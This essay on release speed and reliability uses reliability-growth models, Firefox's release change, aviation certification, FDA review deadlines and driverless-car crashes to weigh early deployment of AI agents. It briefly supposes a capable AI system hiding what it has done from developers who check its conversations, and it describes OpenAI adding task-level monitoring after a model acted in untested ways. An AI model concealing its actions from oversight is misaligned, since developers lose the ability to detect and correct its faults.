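Engineers have a standard way of estimating how much a product improves as people use it and fix its faults. In 1964 James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, compared failures with hours of operation for several kinds of machinery under development. The total number of failures grew more slowly than the hours, and the points lay close to a straight line when he plotted both on logarithmic scales. In the 1970s Larry Crow, of the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), turned this pattern into a statistical model, which engineers now call Crow-AMSAA. It gives the expected number of failures after a total amount of use T:

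N(T) = λT^β

The constant λ sets the scale and β describes the trend. If β is 1, failures keep arriving at the same rate. If β is below 1, they become rarer, and if it is above 1, the product is getting worse. The failure rate at any moment is the slope of the curve, λβT^(β−1), so the average amount of use between failures is:

T^(1−β) / (λβ)

With β = 0.6, the time between failures grows as T^0.4. Ten times the use multiplies it by 10^0.4, or about 2.5. Making it 100 times longer requires 100^(1/0.4), or 100,000, times the use.

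The table applies the formula to an imaginary refund agent with β = 0.6 that has failed 20 times in its first 1,000 conversations.

| Conversations so far | Failures so far | Conversations per failure at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 83 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 209 |
| 100,000 | 317 | 526 |
| 1 million | 1,262 | 1,321 |
| 100 million | 20,000 | 8,333 |

The agent becomes a hundred times more reliable, but customers experience 20,000 failures in the process. If each failure costs the airline $10, that may be a good bargain. At $5,000 each, the failures cost $100 million.

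A supporter of early release could reply that popular products accumulate use quickly. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 started one conversation a week, the product would pass 100 million conversations in under two days. No team of paid testers could match that. But the formula applies to use during which engineers keep finding and fixing the causes of failures. Two days would give them a very long list of failures and almost no time to fix them.

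The quality of that work affects β, and small changes in β greatly change how much use a given improvement requires. A hundredfold improvement takes about 2,200 times the use at β = 0.4 and ten billion times at β = 0.8. A developer that gets better at diagnosing and repairing faults can therefore gain more than one that only adds users.

The curve summarises past failures. Extending it into the future means assuming that people keep using the product in much the same way, that engineers keep working on it as effectively as before and, above all, that their fixes last and don't add new faults. If half of all fixes introduce a new fault of the same kind, a team needs twice as many fixes to make the same progress, and if every fix introduces one, the product doesn't improve at all.

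Hardware engineers can often meet these assumptions, because an engine with a stronger bolt is otherwise the same engine. An AI developer that replaces its model changes much more than the faulty part. The developer can still learn something from conversations with the old model about how customers behave and which requests are difficult. But those conversations are weaker evidence about how often the new model will fail, so the developer can't assume the new model starts at the same point on the curve.

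### Why the last faults take longest

Researchers at NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, argue that waiting for users to report errors is a slow way to improve a system even when every fix lasts. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, analyse a product with M hidden faults, each in a different situation. One situation comes up at random in each round of use. If the product still fails there, the developer repairs that fault with probability p. The expected number of rounds needed to fix everything is:

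(M/p) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

This is the coupon collector's problem, named after someone who buys packets at random to complete a set. Early packets nearly always contain something new, but towards the end almost every packet holds a duplicate. The sum in brackets grows roughly as the logarithm of M, so the total work grows roughly as M log M. With 1,000 faults and p = 0.5, the developer needs about 15,000 rounds, including about 10,400 for the last 100 faults.

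Chang and colleagues compare this with a developer who uses each failure to repair a group of related faults. Suppose a refund agent wrongly denies a refund to a customer whose flight the airline cancelled because of snow. The first developer corrects the agent's handling of snow. The second realises that the agent misreads the policy on all cancellations outside the airline's control, and also corrects its handling of fog, strikes and closed airspace. If the 1,000 faults fall into 100 equal groups and each attempt succeeds a quarter of the time, the second developer needs about 2,100 rounds. The advantage disappears if the faults have little in common or if broad repairs rarely work.

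These formulas assume that every situation is equally likely and that repairs never break anything else. Real products get far more than one report per round, and their users meet common situations much more often than rare ones. Developers would therefore fix common faults sooner, and rare ones later, than the formulas predict. Chang and colleagues also warn that each retraining can break something that used to work. They still want developers to learn from failures after release, but they object to patching individual errors without asking what else has the same cause, which someone who understands the task has to work out.

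### What happened when Firefox sped up

The web browser Firefox is an unusually good test of faster releases because its developer, Mozilla, changed its release schedule while working on the same product. Until March 2011, Mozilla released a major version about once a year. It then switched to one every six weeks, partly to compete with Google's Chrome. *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2014) compared versions from about a year before and a year after the switch, using automatic crash reports and Mozilla's records of bugs linked to those crashes.

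| Measure | Yearly major releases | Six-week major releases |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported per day after release | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Crashes per day | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Median running time before a crash | 11 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Median time to fix a bug found after release | 16 days | 6 days |
| Share of those bugs fixed | at least half in almost every version | less than half in every version |

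The running times cover only sessions that ended in a crash, so they don't mean that Firefox crashed every few minutes. But when the faster releases crashed, they crashed sooner. One Mozilla engineer told the researchers that other large projects at the time, including changes to memory use, might explain part of the difference.

Faster repair is one of the main benefits that supporters of early release expect. Firefox's median repair time fell under the new schedule, but the median covers only the bugs that Mozilla fixed. An engineer explained that the team pushed harder bugs into later releases, which would lower the median even if nobody worked any faster. Developers also received more bug reports during testing, an average of 10.7 a day under the new schedule compared with 2.6 under the old one, although a few busy versions account for most of that gap.

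A blog post, *Rapid releases and crashes*, gives more favourable figures: 1.8 crashes per 100 daily users for a late version of Firefox 3.6, 1.6 for Firefox 4, 1.4 for Firefox 5 and 1.6 for Firefox 6. A reader who worked with such data replied that the numbers were "so shaky", partly because they also depended on how much malicious software was in circulation. The figures are consistent with stability staying the same, but are too rough to show that it improved.

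Mozilla had changed its development process as well as its release schedule. Each version took at least 18 weeks to pass through a series of test groups, and a new version entered the series every six weeks. The groups grew from about 100,000 people to a million and then ten million before Mozilla released the version to all of its more than 100 million users. If a feature wasn't ready, engineers could switch it off and try again in the next version, so they had less reason to rush it. Firefox therefore shows that a company can release often while still testing each version for months, but it doesn't support shortening the tests themselves.

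Under the new schedule, users moved to new versions faster and spent less time exposed to security holes that Mozilla had already fixed. But Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues found in *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* that almost 20% of users stayed on old versions for a long time. Many were companies that had no time to check each release against their own systems, and Mozilla eventually offered them an edition with less frequent releases. An airline that has tested its refund agent with one model has the same reason to want that model to stay available.

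The comparison covers only five major versions from the new schedule, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that nothing changed. Firefox is also conventional software, so the results may not carry over to AI models.

### Faster releases with AI-written code

Surveys cover many more companies than the Firefox research, though in less detail. DORA, a research programme at Google, has surveyed software professionals for more than a decade and repeatedly found that teams that release often also tend to have fewer failed releases and recover from failures faster. This supports the idea that speed and stability can go together, but well-run teams may simply be better at both, in which case a badly run team that copied their schedule could get only more failures.

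The case for early release is less clear when teams write code with AI. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (2024) estimated that a 25% increase in AI use went with a 7.2% fall in the stability of software delivery. It suggested that AI lets people write code faster, so they put more of it into each release, and DORA had long linked larger releases with more failures. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that AI use now went with faster delivery but still with less stability. Both findings are associations based on what people said about their own teams, so they can't show that AI made delivery less stable.

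Records from one company suggest the opposite. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a firm that told its developers to double their output with AI. At the level of AI use the firm had reached by April 2026, each developer was submitting about 1.8 times as many code changes, while the number of reverts (changes that cancel an earlier one) had risen by 40%. Reverts therefore made up a slightly smaller share of all changes.

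The share of the firm's code changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. People revert a change only after someone notices a problem with it, so a low revert rate can mean that the code is good or that people are missing its faults. The study's figures can't fully separate these explanations.

AI-written code doesn't inevitably get less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined tens of thousands of code changes per quarter and found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often, typically by about eight percentage points. The gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, which suggests that it comes from a few very active contributors rather than from AI-written code in general.

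### When learning by release works

In the growth formula, failures become rarer only if people respond to them. Someone has to notice a failure, find its cause, make a lasting repair and deliver it while it still matters. If a developer succeeds at each of these four steps 80% of the time, only 41% of failures lead to an improvement (0.8⁴). Learning by release also depends on a fifth condition, that users can survive the failures and recover from them.

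For early release to improve a product, its failures must be visible. Customers complain when an AI agent refuses a valid refund, but few complain when it pays too much, and a skipped identity check may never be discovered. A developer can find more of these failures by checking a random sample of conversations instead of waiting for complaints. This gets harder if a very capable system can hide what it has done.

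Developers must also be able to trace failures to a cause. A software engineer can often find the line of code that made a browser crash. AI developers can record which model, instructions and tools produced a bad answer, but may still not know why the model gave it. If they guess wrong, they may correct one symptom and leave the fault in place, as in the example of the snow cancellation.

Releasing a product early makes sense only if people can recover from its failures. An airline can apologise and pay a refund it wrongly refused, but nobody can undo a death or take back a model's weights after a leak. In the growth formula, every failure is one more piece of information, but an experiment isn't useful if a single bad result does more harm than all the later improvements could justify. Limits on what an agent can do make recovery easier. A refund agent that can't pay more than $500 can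 make many mistakes before it does serious damage. Waymo and Cruise, two American companies that put driverless cars on public roads, faced a much harder version of the problem.

For early release to keep improving a product, fixes must carry over to later versions. A payment limit in the airline's own software stays in place when the model changes, but a correction that the developer trained into one model may be missing from the next. A test carries over more easily than such a correction, because a developer that saves the conversation in which the agent failed can check every future model on the same request.

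The last condition is that developers fix faults before the next version replaces the one they are studying. For this, the size of each release matters as much as its frequency. Suppose users and engineers remove half of the remaining faults every four weeks. The table compares three invented schedules over the long run.

| Release schedule | Faults just after a release | Average number of faults |
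|---|---|---|
| One large release a year, with 100 new faults | 100 | 11 |
| A small update every six weeks, with 100 new faults a year in total | 18 | 11 |
| A completely new model every six weeks, each with 100 new faults | 100 | 62 |

As supporters of frequent releases promise, small updates never expose users to many faults at once. The average number of faults users face doesn't change, because the same number arrives each year and developers take just as long to remove them. But if every release replaces the whole product, developers keep losing the benefit of their earlier work, and users face nearly six times as many faults on average.

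AI products fall somewhere between the second and third rows. Developers reuse training data, tests and methods, so a new model should avoid some of its predecessor's faults and may start with fewer than 100. But a company that replaces its model every six weeks can't assume its updates are small just because they are frequent.

Developers can arrange a release to meet more of these conditions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff access to a model that could work for very long periods. The model behaved in ways that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model, added monitoring that followed a whole task rather than single actions, and then restored limited access. Monitoring made the failures visible, the pause gave engineers time to fix them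 before more people used the model, and the new tests can be reused on later models.

This is OpenAI's own account, and the company concluded from it that iterative deployment works. The episode is good evidence that real use can reveal faults that pre-release tests miss. But OpenAI found those faults by monitoring its own staff's use, so it didn't need a public release.

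## Why do safety-critical industries use long design cycles?

Releasing a product and then fixing the faults found in use doesn't suit an airliner's flight controls, because a single failure can kill everyone on board. Aviation rules therefore require catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this requirement isn't excessive. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a system that only just meets it has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, and each aircraft has many such systems.

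Engineers have to show that a system meets this requirement before passengers depend on it. They can't do that by testing alone, so they spend much of a long design cycle on work that makes up for what tests can't prove.

### What a test without failures can prove

If a system fails at a rate of p per hour, its chance of running for n hours without failing is about e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n hours without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the system's failure rate is below 3/n.

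*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the same "rule of three" for drug trials in which nobody suffers a particular side effect. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000.

The table shows how long engineers would have to test a system, without a single failure, to support claims about its failure rate.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | With 10 copies running nonstop | With 10,000 copies running nonstop |
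|---|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 12.5 days | 18 minutes |
| One per million hours | 3 million | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| One per billion hours | 3 billion | 34,000 years | 34 years |

If one failure occurred during the test, the engineers would need about 4.7 billion hours of testing in total to support the claim in the last row.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider a stricter requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers with 10,000 copies of such a system would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and Butler and Finelli note that cost rarely allows more than ten copies. Reliability-growth models don't solve the problem either. When the researchers extended the growth curves of six experimental programs, they found that exposing the last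 bug engineers had to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Faster tests help with some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers could reach the same standard in about 16 days if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs every second, so its tests can't run much faster than real use. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Computers have become much cheaper since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, write that very long simulated tests are now feasible, but that engineers then have to worry about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks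 the results is correct.

In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a clean record should lead someone to expect. If a person knows nothing else about a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing, its chance of surviving another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours in testing without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. Greater confidence requires evidence from outside the test, such as knowledge of how the system works.

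### Why backup systems fail together

Aircraft designers protect against broken hardware by installing several computers and using the answer that most of them give. Suppose each of three computers gives a wrong answer on one input in a million. If their failures are independent, at least two will be wrong on the same input only about three times in a trillion. Testers can measure each computer's failure rate and use it to calculate the rate for the whole group.

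Copies of a program all contain the same bugs, so designers sometimes ask separate teams to write separate versions. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. On average, each version failed on seven inputs in 10,000, but versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for everyone. Using separate versions still made systems more reliable in such experiments, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently.

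Testers can easily miss failures that software versions share. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A team could test the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If it then assumed that the versions failed independently, it would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

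AI agents have the same problem. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their error rates is misleading. If an airline has one copy of a model propose refunds and a second copy approve them, both may misread the refund policy in the same way.

### How aircraft software wins approval

Because testing can't prove that software is reliable enough, aviation authorities also judge how engineers specified, built and checked it. The main standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 with its European counterpart, EUROCAE.

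The work starts with a hazard analysis of the aircraft rather than the software. Engineers consider what could go wrong with each function and how bad the result would be. For example, an autopilot might push the nose down without a command. The severity of the worst result determines the software's level, which determines how much work the standard requires.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives that need an independent check |
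|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, with a much heavier workload for the crew and possible injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

The engineers also decide what protection the aircraft needs if the software fails. Civil aircraft rules require that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, so any function whose failure could cause one needs a backup or an independent check.

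The developer then agrees on a plan with the authority and writes the requirements. The developer refines broad requirements, such as holding the aircraft's altitude within a certain range, into detailed ones that a programmer can turn into code. A record links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A reviewer can follow these links in both directions to find code with no established purpose and requirements that nobody has tested.

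The testers write their tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. For level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program sounds an alarm if the aircraft is low and either the wheels or the flaps are up. These three conditions have eight possible combinations, and the testers need to test at least four of them. If the tests leave some of the code unexercised, the testers have to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code is unnecessary.

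For the most critical software, someone other than the author checks much of this work. The authority, or people acting for it, audits the project and reviews a final summary. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't certify software separately. It approves aircraft, engines and propellers, because the danger from a program depends on what it controls. A developer that later changes the program must work out what the change affects and recheck those parts. This makes every release expensive, so developers have a reason to release rarely.

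Other industries, including nuclear power in Britain, also require a safety case, a document in which the developer argues that the system is acceptably safe and gives evidence for each step of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to include their doubts as well, and to answer each one or openly accept the remaining risk, because people who already believe a system is safe may collect only the evidence that agrees with them. In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), the National Research Council asks developers to state exactly what they are claiming, since no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

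Aviation's record suggests that the procedure is good at turning requirements into correct software. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to check software against its requirements. They attribute the accidents that have happened to wrong or missing requirements, which may come from a poor hazard analysis or wider failures in the organisation.

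This record doesn't show which of the 71 objectives matter, or how reliable the next product will be. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded all n times it was tried, and nothing else is known about it, its chance of succeeding next time is (n+1)/(n+2). After ten successes, it still has a one-in-twelve chance of failing. They also objected that the aviation standard of the time relied on good practice and gave no numerical failure rate for software, because nobody could verify one. Eighteen years later, they still found little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices help.

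Designers can also rely less on the software. Under British nuclear guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini describe them, engineers were to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed. The plant had to have separate protection for those failures.

### The case against "fly-fix-fly"

Aerospace engineers use the phrase "fly-fix-fly" for operating a system, fixing whatever goes wrong and operating it again. In *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) accept that this can make a system safer. They say it works best when the system was rigorously engineered and nearly perfect to begin with, and the fixes don't change the design much. But they object to treating a long history of fixes as proof of safety.

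If a company drives a vehicle for a million miles, then finds and corrects a serious fault, those miles tested only the uncorrected version. Koopman and colleagues argue that the company must start counting again from zero unless its engineers can show by analysis that the fix added no new fault. Under that rule, a developer that retrains its model every six weeks could never have more than six weeks of evidence about the current version.

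Koopman and colleagues also criticise the practice of discounting a failure because the developer has issued a patch or couldn't reproduce the problem. If the developer can always find such a reason, no number of failures will count against the product. To justify removing a failure from the record, the developer would have to show that it had found and corrected the true cause, which is especially hard when the fix is to retrain a model.

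Even if every fix works, removing rare faults one at a time improves reliability very slowly. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A product with 1,000 such faults would fail about once every five years. Fixing the fault behind one failure would reduce the failure rate by only a tenth of a percent, and finding half of the faults would take about 3,500 years of running. Running many copies at once would shorten the wait, but users would still experience about 500 failures.

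Supporters of early release can reply that most products don't need such reliability. A text editor that fails once in five years is excellent. The criticism applies to products whose rare failures kill people, and to companies that claim those products are safe because they have fixed every failure they have seen.

### Why these methods fit learned models badly

DO-178C assumes that engineers can write down what the software should do and read the code to see how it does it. AI developers often train a model because they can't write a full specification. An airline can specify that refunds over $500 need approval, but it can't list every message a customer might send and the right reply to each.

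A reviewer can ask which requirement a line of aircraft code serves, but can't usefully ask that about one of a language model's billions of weights, so nobody can review the model's design by reading it. Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't help, because the program that runs a language model mostly multiplies numbers in the same way whatever the customer asks. A handful of conversations could run nearly all of that code without testing how the model answers questions about the refund policy.

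Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers can verify a life-critical system only if they design it for verification, with few interacting parts and failures that are simple to model. Large neural networks have many interacting parts, and their failures are hard to model.

Hazard analysis is also harder when one company develops a model and another uses it. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the developer of a general-purpose model can't do the analysis because it doesn't know where people will use the model. An airline using the model knows how it will use it but can't inspect how it works. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want model developers to work through representative uses in detail with the companies that build products on their models.

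Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the AI industry's usual tests, such as trying to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming), are enough for critical uses. They think such tests give very low confidence, because nobody has a theory that connects good results on a sample of inputs with good behaviour on all the others. They also argue that applying everyday methods more carefully can't make a system reliable enough for critical uses, which need different methods and usually a simpler, more conservative design.

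Their main practical suggestion is to surround the model with guards, simple programs that engineers can verify, like the payment software that enforces the $500 limit. Guards work well when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Payment software can compare two numbers, but no simple program can tell whether a chatbot's medical advice suits a patient with three illnesses. Many of the most valuable uses of AI are also hard to check, so guards can limit the damage a model does but don't make the model itself dependable.

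AI products have a statistical advantage over aircraft because they can accumulate hours of use quickly. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 spent an hour a week with it, they would reach three billion hours in six weeks. That would be just enough to support a claim of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, provided none occurred and someone would have noticed if one had. But those users would have taken the risk before the evidence was complete, and a new model often replaces the old one after about six weeks. The result would also apply only to ordinary use, and hours of recipe advice reveal little about how the model handles questions about drug doses.

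The difference in pace has already caused a dispute in defence. In 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts for work with four commercial AI models. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the contracts appeared to allow. She judged from public information that the models would probably not meet the usual standards for critical military uses, though she accepted that some experimental projects might not need such tests. She also said critical systems have always needed an independent assessment of the supplier's claims.

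### How a long process missed the fault in the 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, and the FAA certified it in 2017. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added a program called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS acted on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

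Bloomfield and Rushby call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes a typical but egregious example of a failure in requirements, because nobody had dealt with the likelihood and dangers of a fault in one sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated unwanted activation of MCAS as "major" rather than catastrophic, which made relying on a single sensor seem acceptable. Later steps could not easily correct the mistake because each started from the original hazard analysis. If the requirements are wrong, a program can pass every test based on them and still do something deadly.

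A US House committee concluded in 2020 that competition from Airbus's A320neo had put Boeing under heavy financial pressure, and that the company had tried hard to cut costs on the 737 MAX and keep to its schedule. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, so some of the people checking the aircraft worked for a company under pressure to finish it.

The committee's findings show that schedule pressure can affect a process lasting years, but they don't prove that a later deadline would have saved the aircraft. One independent engineer with the authority to challenge the hazard rating might have found the fault in a week, whereas another year of work based on that rating might have added only documentation.

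### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Medicine allows a more direct comparison between hurried and unhurried reviews. In 1992 the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Congress shortened the deadline for standard reviews to ten months in 1997 and kept the deadline for priority drugs at six months.

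*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn of Harvard, reported that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were four to five times as likely to need a serious safety warning later or to leave the market for safety reasons. According to Relias Media's *News Briefs*, these drugs did worse than both drugs approved faster and drugs that missed the deadline. One of the drugs approved just before the deadline was the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

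The FDA found errors in Carpenter's data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter admitted mistakes but replied that the FDA's records also contained errors and that his conclusion still held. In the corrected figures, the 88 drugs approved near their deadlines between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem later, which amounts to about 13 drugs. By ordinary statistical methods, the underlying rate could be from 9% to 24%. With so few cases, any estimate of the deadline's effect is uncertain, even if every record is right.

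The pattern has more than one possible explanation. Reviewers may have skipped checks as a deadline approached. Or difficult drugs, which take longer to review, may have piled up just before the deadline and caused more trouble because they were difficult. Drugs that missed the deadline had a better record, which counts against the second explanation because many of them were presumably difficult too, although they may also have received extra scrutiny.

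If the first explanation is right, the length of a review matters less than whether reviewers can keep working when they still have doubts. Drugs approved well before the deadline did better than those approved just before it, although their reviews were shorter. Carpenter and colleagues, quoted in Psychiatric Times, proposed relying more on staff and less on deadlines. With more reviewers, the FDA could find more problems in each month of review without making patients wait longer.

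Even a long review misses many dangers. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites research showing that about a third of the new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed a significant safety action, usually a new boxed warning, the FDA's strongest kind. Trials with a few thousand patients can't reliably find side effects that affect one person in 10,000. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes how the FDA has increasingly turned to studying drugs both before and after approval. Medicine does learn about some dangers after release, but only once trials have ruled out the more common ones.

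### What waiting costs

Delay also harms people, though the victims are harder to identify. AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters in 1988 because patients were dying while waiting for drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, so new drugs reached patients 14 months sooner on average.

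Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year. If extra review delayed it by 14 months, about 1,170 people would die whom the drug could have saved. If that review cut the chance of missing a deadly side effect from 15% to 5%, it would save lives overall only if the side effect would otherwise kill more than about 11,700 people before anyone stopped it. These numbers are invented, but they show why a dying patient with no other treatment may reasonably want a fast review. Patients lose little by waiting for a new painkiller if older ones work about as well, so even a small risk of heart attacks can justify a long review.

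Slow approval can also keep old technology in use. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that some spacecraft used slow computers with little memory, partly because certifying newer ones took so long. Engineers had to write software that fit those limits and couldn't make full use of programming methods that might have prevented mistakes.

The right standard depends on what the new system replaces. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery. Human surgeons make mistakes fairly often, so even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the danger to patients, and it might make possible operations that no surgeon could attempt. Requiring the robot to meet the standard for flight controls could lead to more deaths than it prevented. Its makers would still need good evidence that it was safer than a surgeon, but that evidence would be much easier to collect. If surgeons make a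 fatal mistake in one operation in 1,000, then by the rule of three about 3,000 robotic operations without one would be enough, provided that the patients and procedures were comparable.

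## What did self-driving cars show about fast and slow deployment?

Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, and in 2013 about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. If driverless cars were safer than human drivers, delaying their release would lead to more deaths. Several companies have tested or sold driverless rides on public roads, some rolling them out much faster than others, and US law requires them to report their crashes.

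Two studies led by Nidhi Kalra at RAND, an American research organisation, seem to give opposite advice. The first concluded that developers can't prove a driverless car safe by test-driving it before release. The second concluded that waiting for much safer cars would lead to many avoidable deaths.

### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a self-driving car must drive without a failure to show that it fails no more often than a human driver. For deaths, the rule of three gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

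| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row needs a different formula. If people die at a rate H per mile with human drivers and λ with driverless cars, the number of miles needed is:

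n = λ × (2.487 / (H − λ))²

The smaller a safety improvement is, the more miles of driving it takes to detect. A test with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement would take 215 billion miles of driving if the car were 5% safer.

These figures assume the developer has no evidence except miles on the road and the car's true failure rate stays the same. They also treat the human death rate as exactly known, which makes the test look shorter than it would be. Kalra and Paddock recommended adding simulations, tests of particular situations and small pilot programmes, along with regulations designed to change as evidence came in. They expected some uncertainty to remain when the cars went on sale.

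### Why RAND favoured releasing cars early

RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Kalra and David Groves, compared allowing driverless cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In 500 modeled scenarios, waiting never saved more lives over the long term, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

In one example from RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), self-driving cars that go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers, and become about 90% safer by 2035 would save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If the public has to wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, the cars would save 580,000 lives by 2070, even though people adopt them faster.

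Very little of that difference comes from the first cars being 10% safer. If they drove 1% of American miles, or 30 billion a year, they would save about 33 lives a year, because human drivers would cause about 327 deaths over that distance. Most of the lives are saved later, when the cars are much safer and drive most of the miles. RAND's conclusion therefore depends on early sales making the cars improve sooner.

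The simulations could not test that assumption, because users enter the speed of adoption and improvement and the model calculates the resulting deaths (Kalra and Groves, 2017, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*). Waiting led to no additional deaths only when the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which the researchers considered implausible.

The two studies are also hard to combine in practice. A regulator who wanted to admit cars that were 10% safer would have to confirm that a car met that standard, which by the first study's formula would take about 51 billion miles of testing. RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached such a threshold. Kalra also thought that public anger after a crash could halt the whole industry, and that the right time for release was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect.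 Her husband was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company. RAND disclosed this and said it had not influenced the research.

### Uber's fatal crash

In March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

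The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her. Its software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It detected the coming collision with 1.2 seconds left, too late to avoid it. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in that situation and to rely on the human operator instead. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

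Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, and in autumn 2017 it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Uber told the NTSB that using one operator per car allowed it to run more test cars. The company had no safety division or formal safety plan, and it rarely checked the video of its operators, although it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules in 11 months.

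The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It also criticised Arizona's weak oversight and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said Uber "did not make safety the top priority", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. It then restarted on a one-mile loop with two operators, Volvo's braking switched on, and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided hitting Herzberg.

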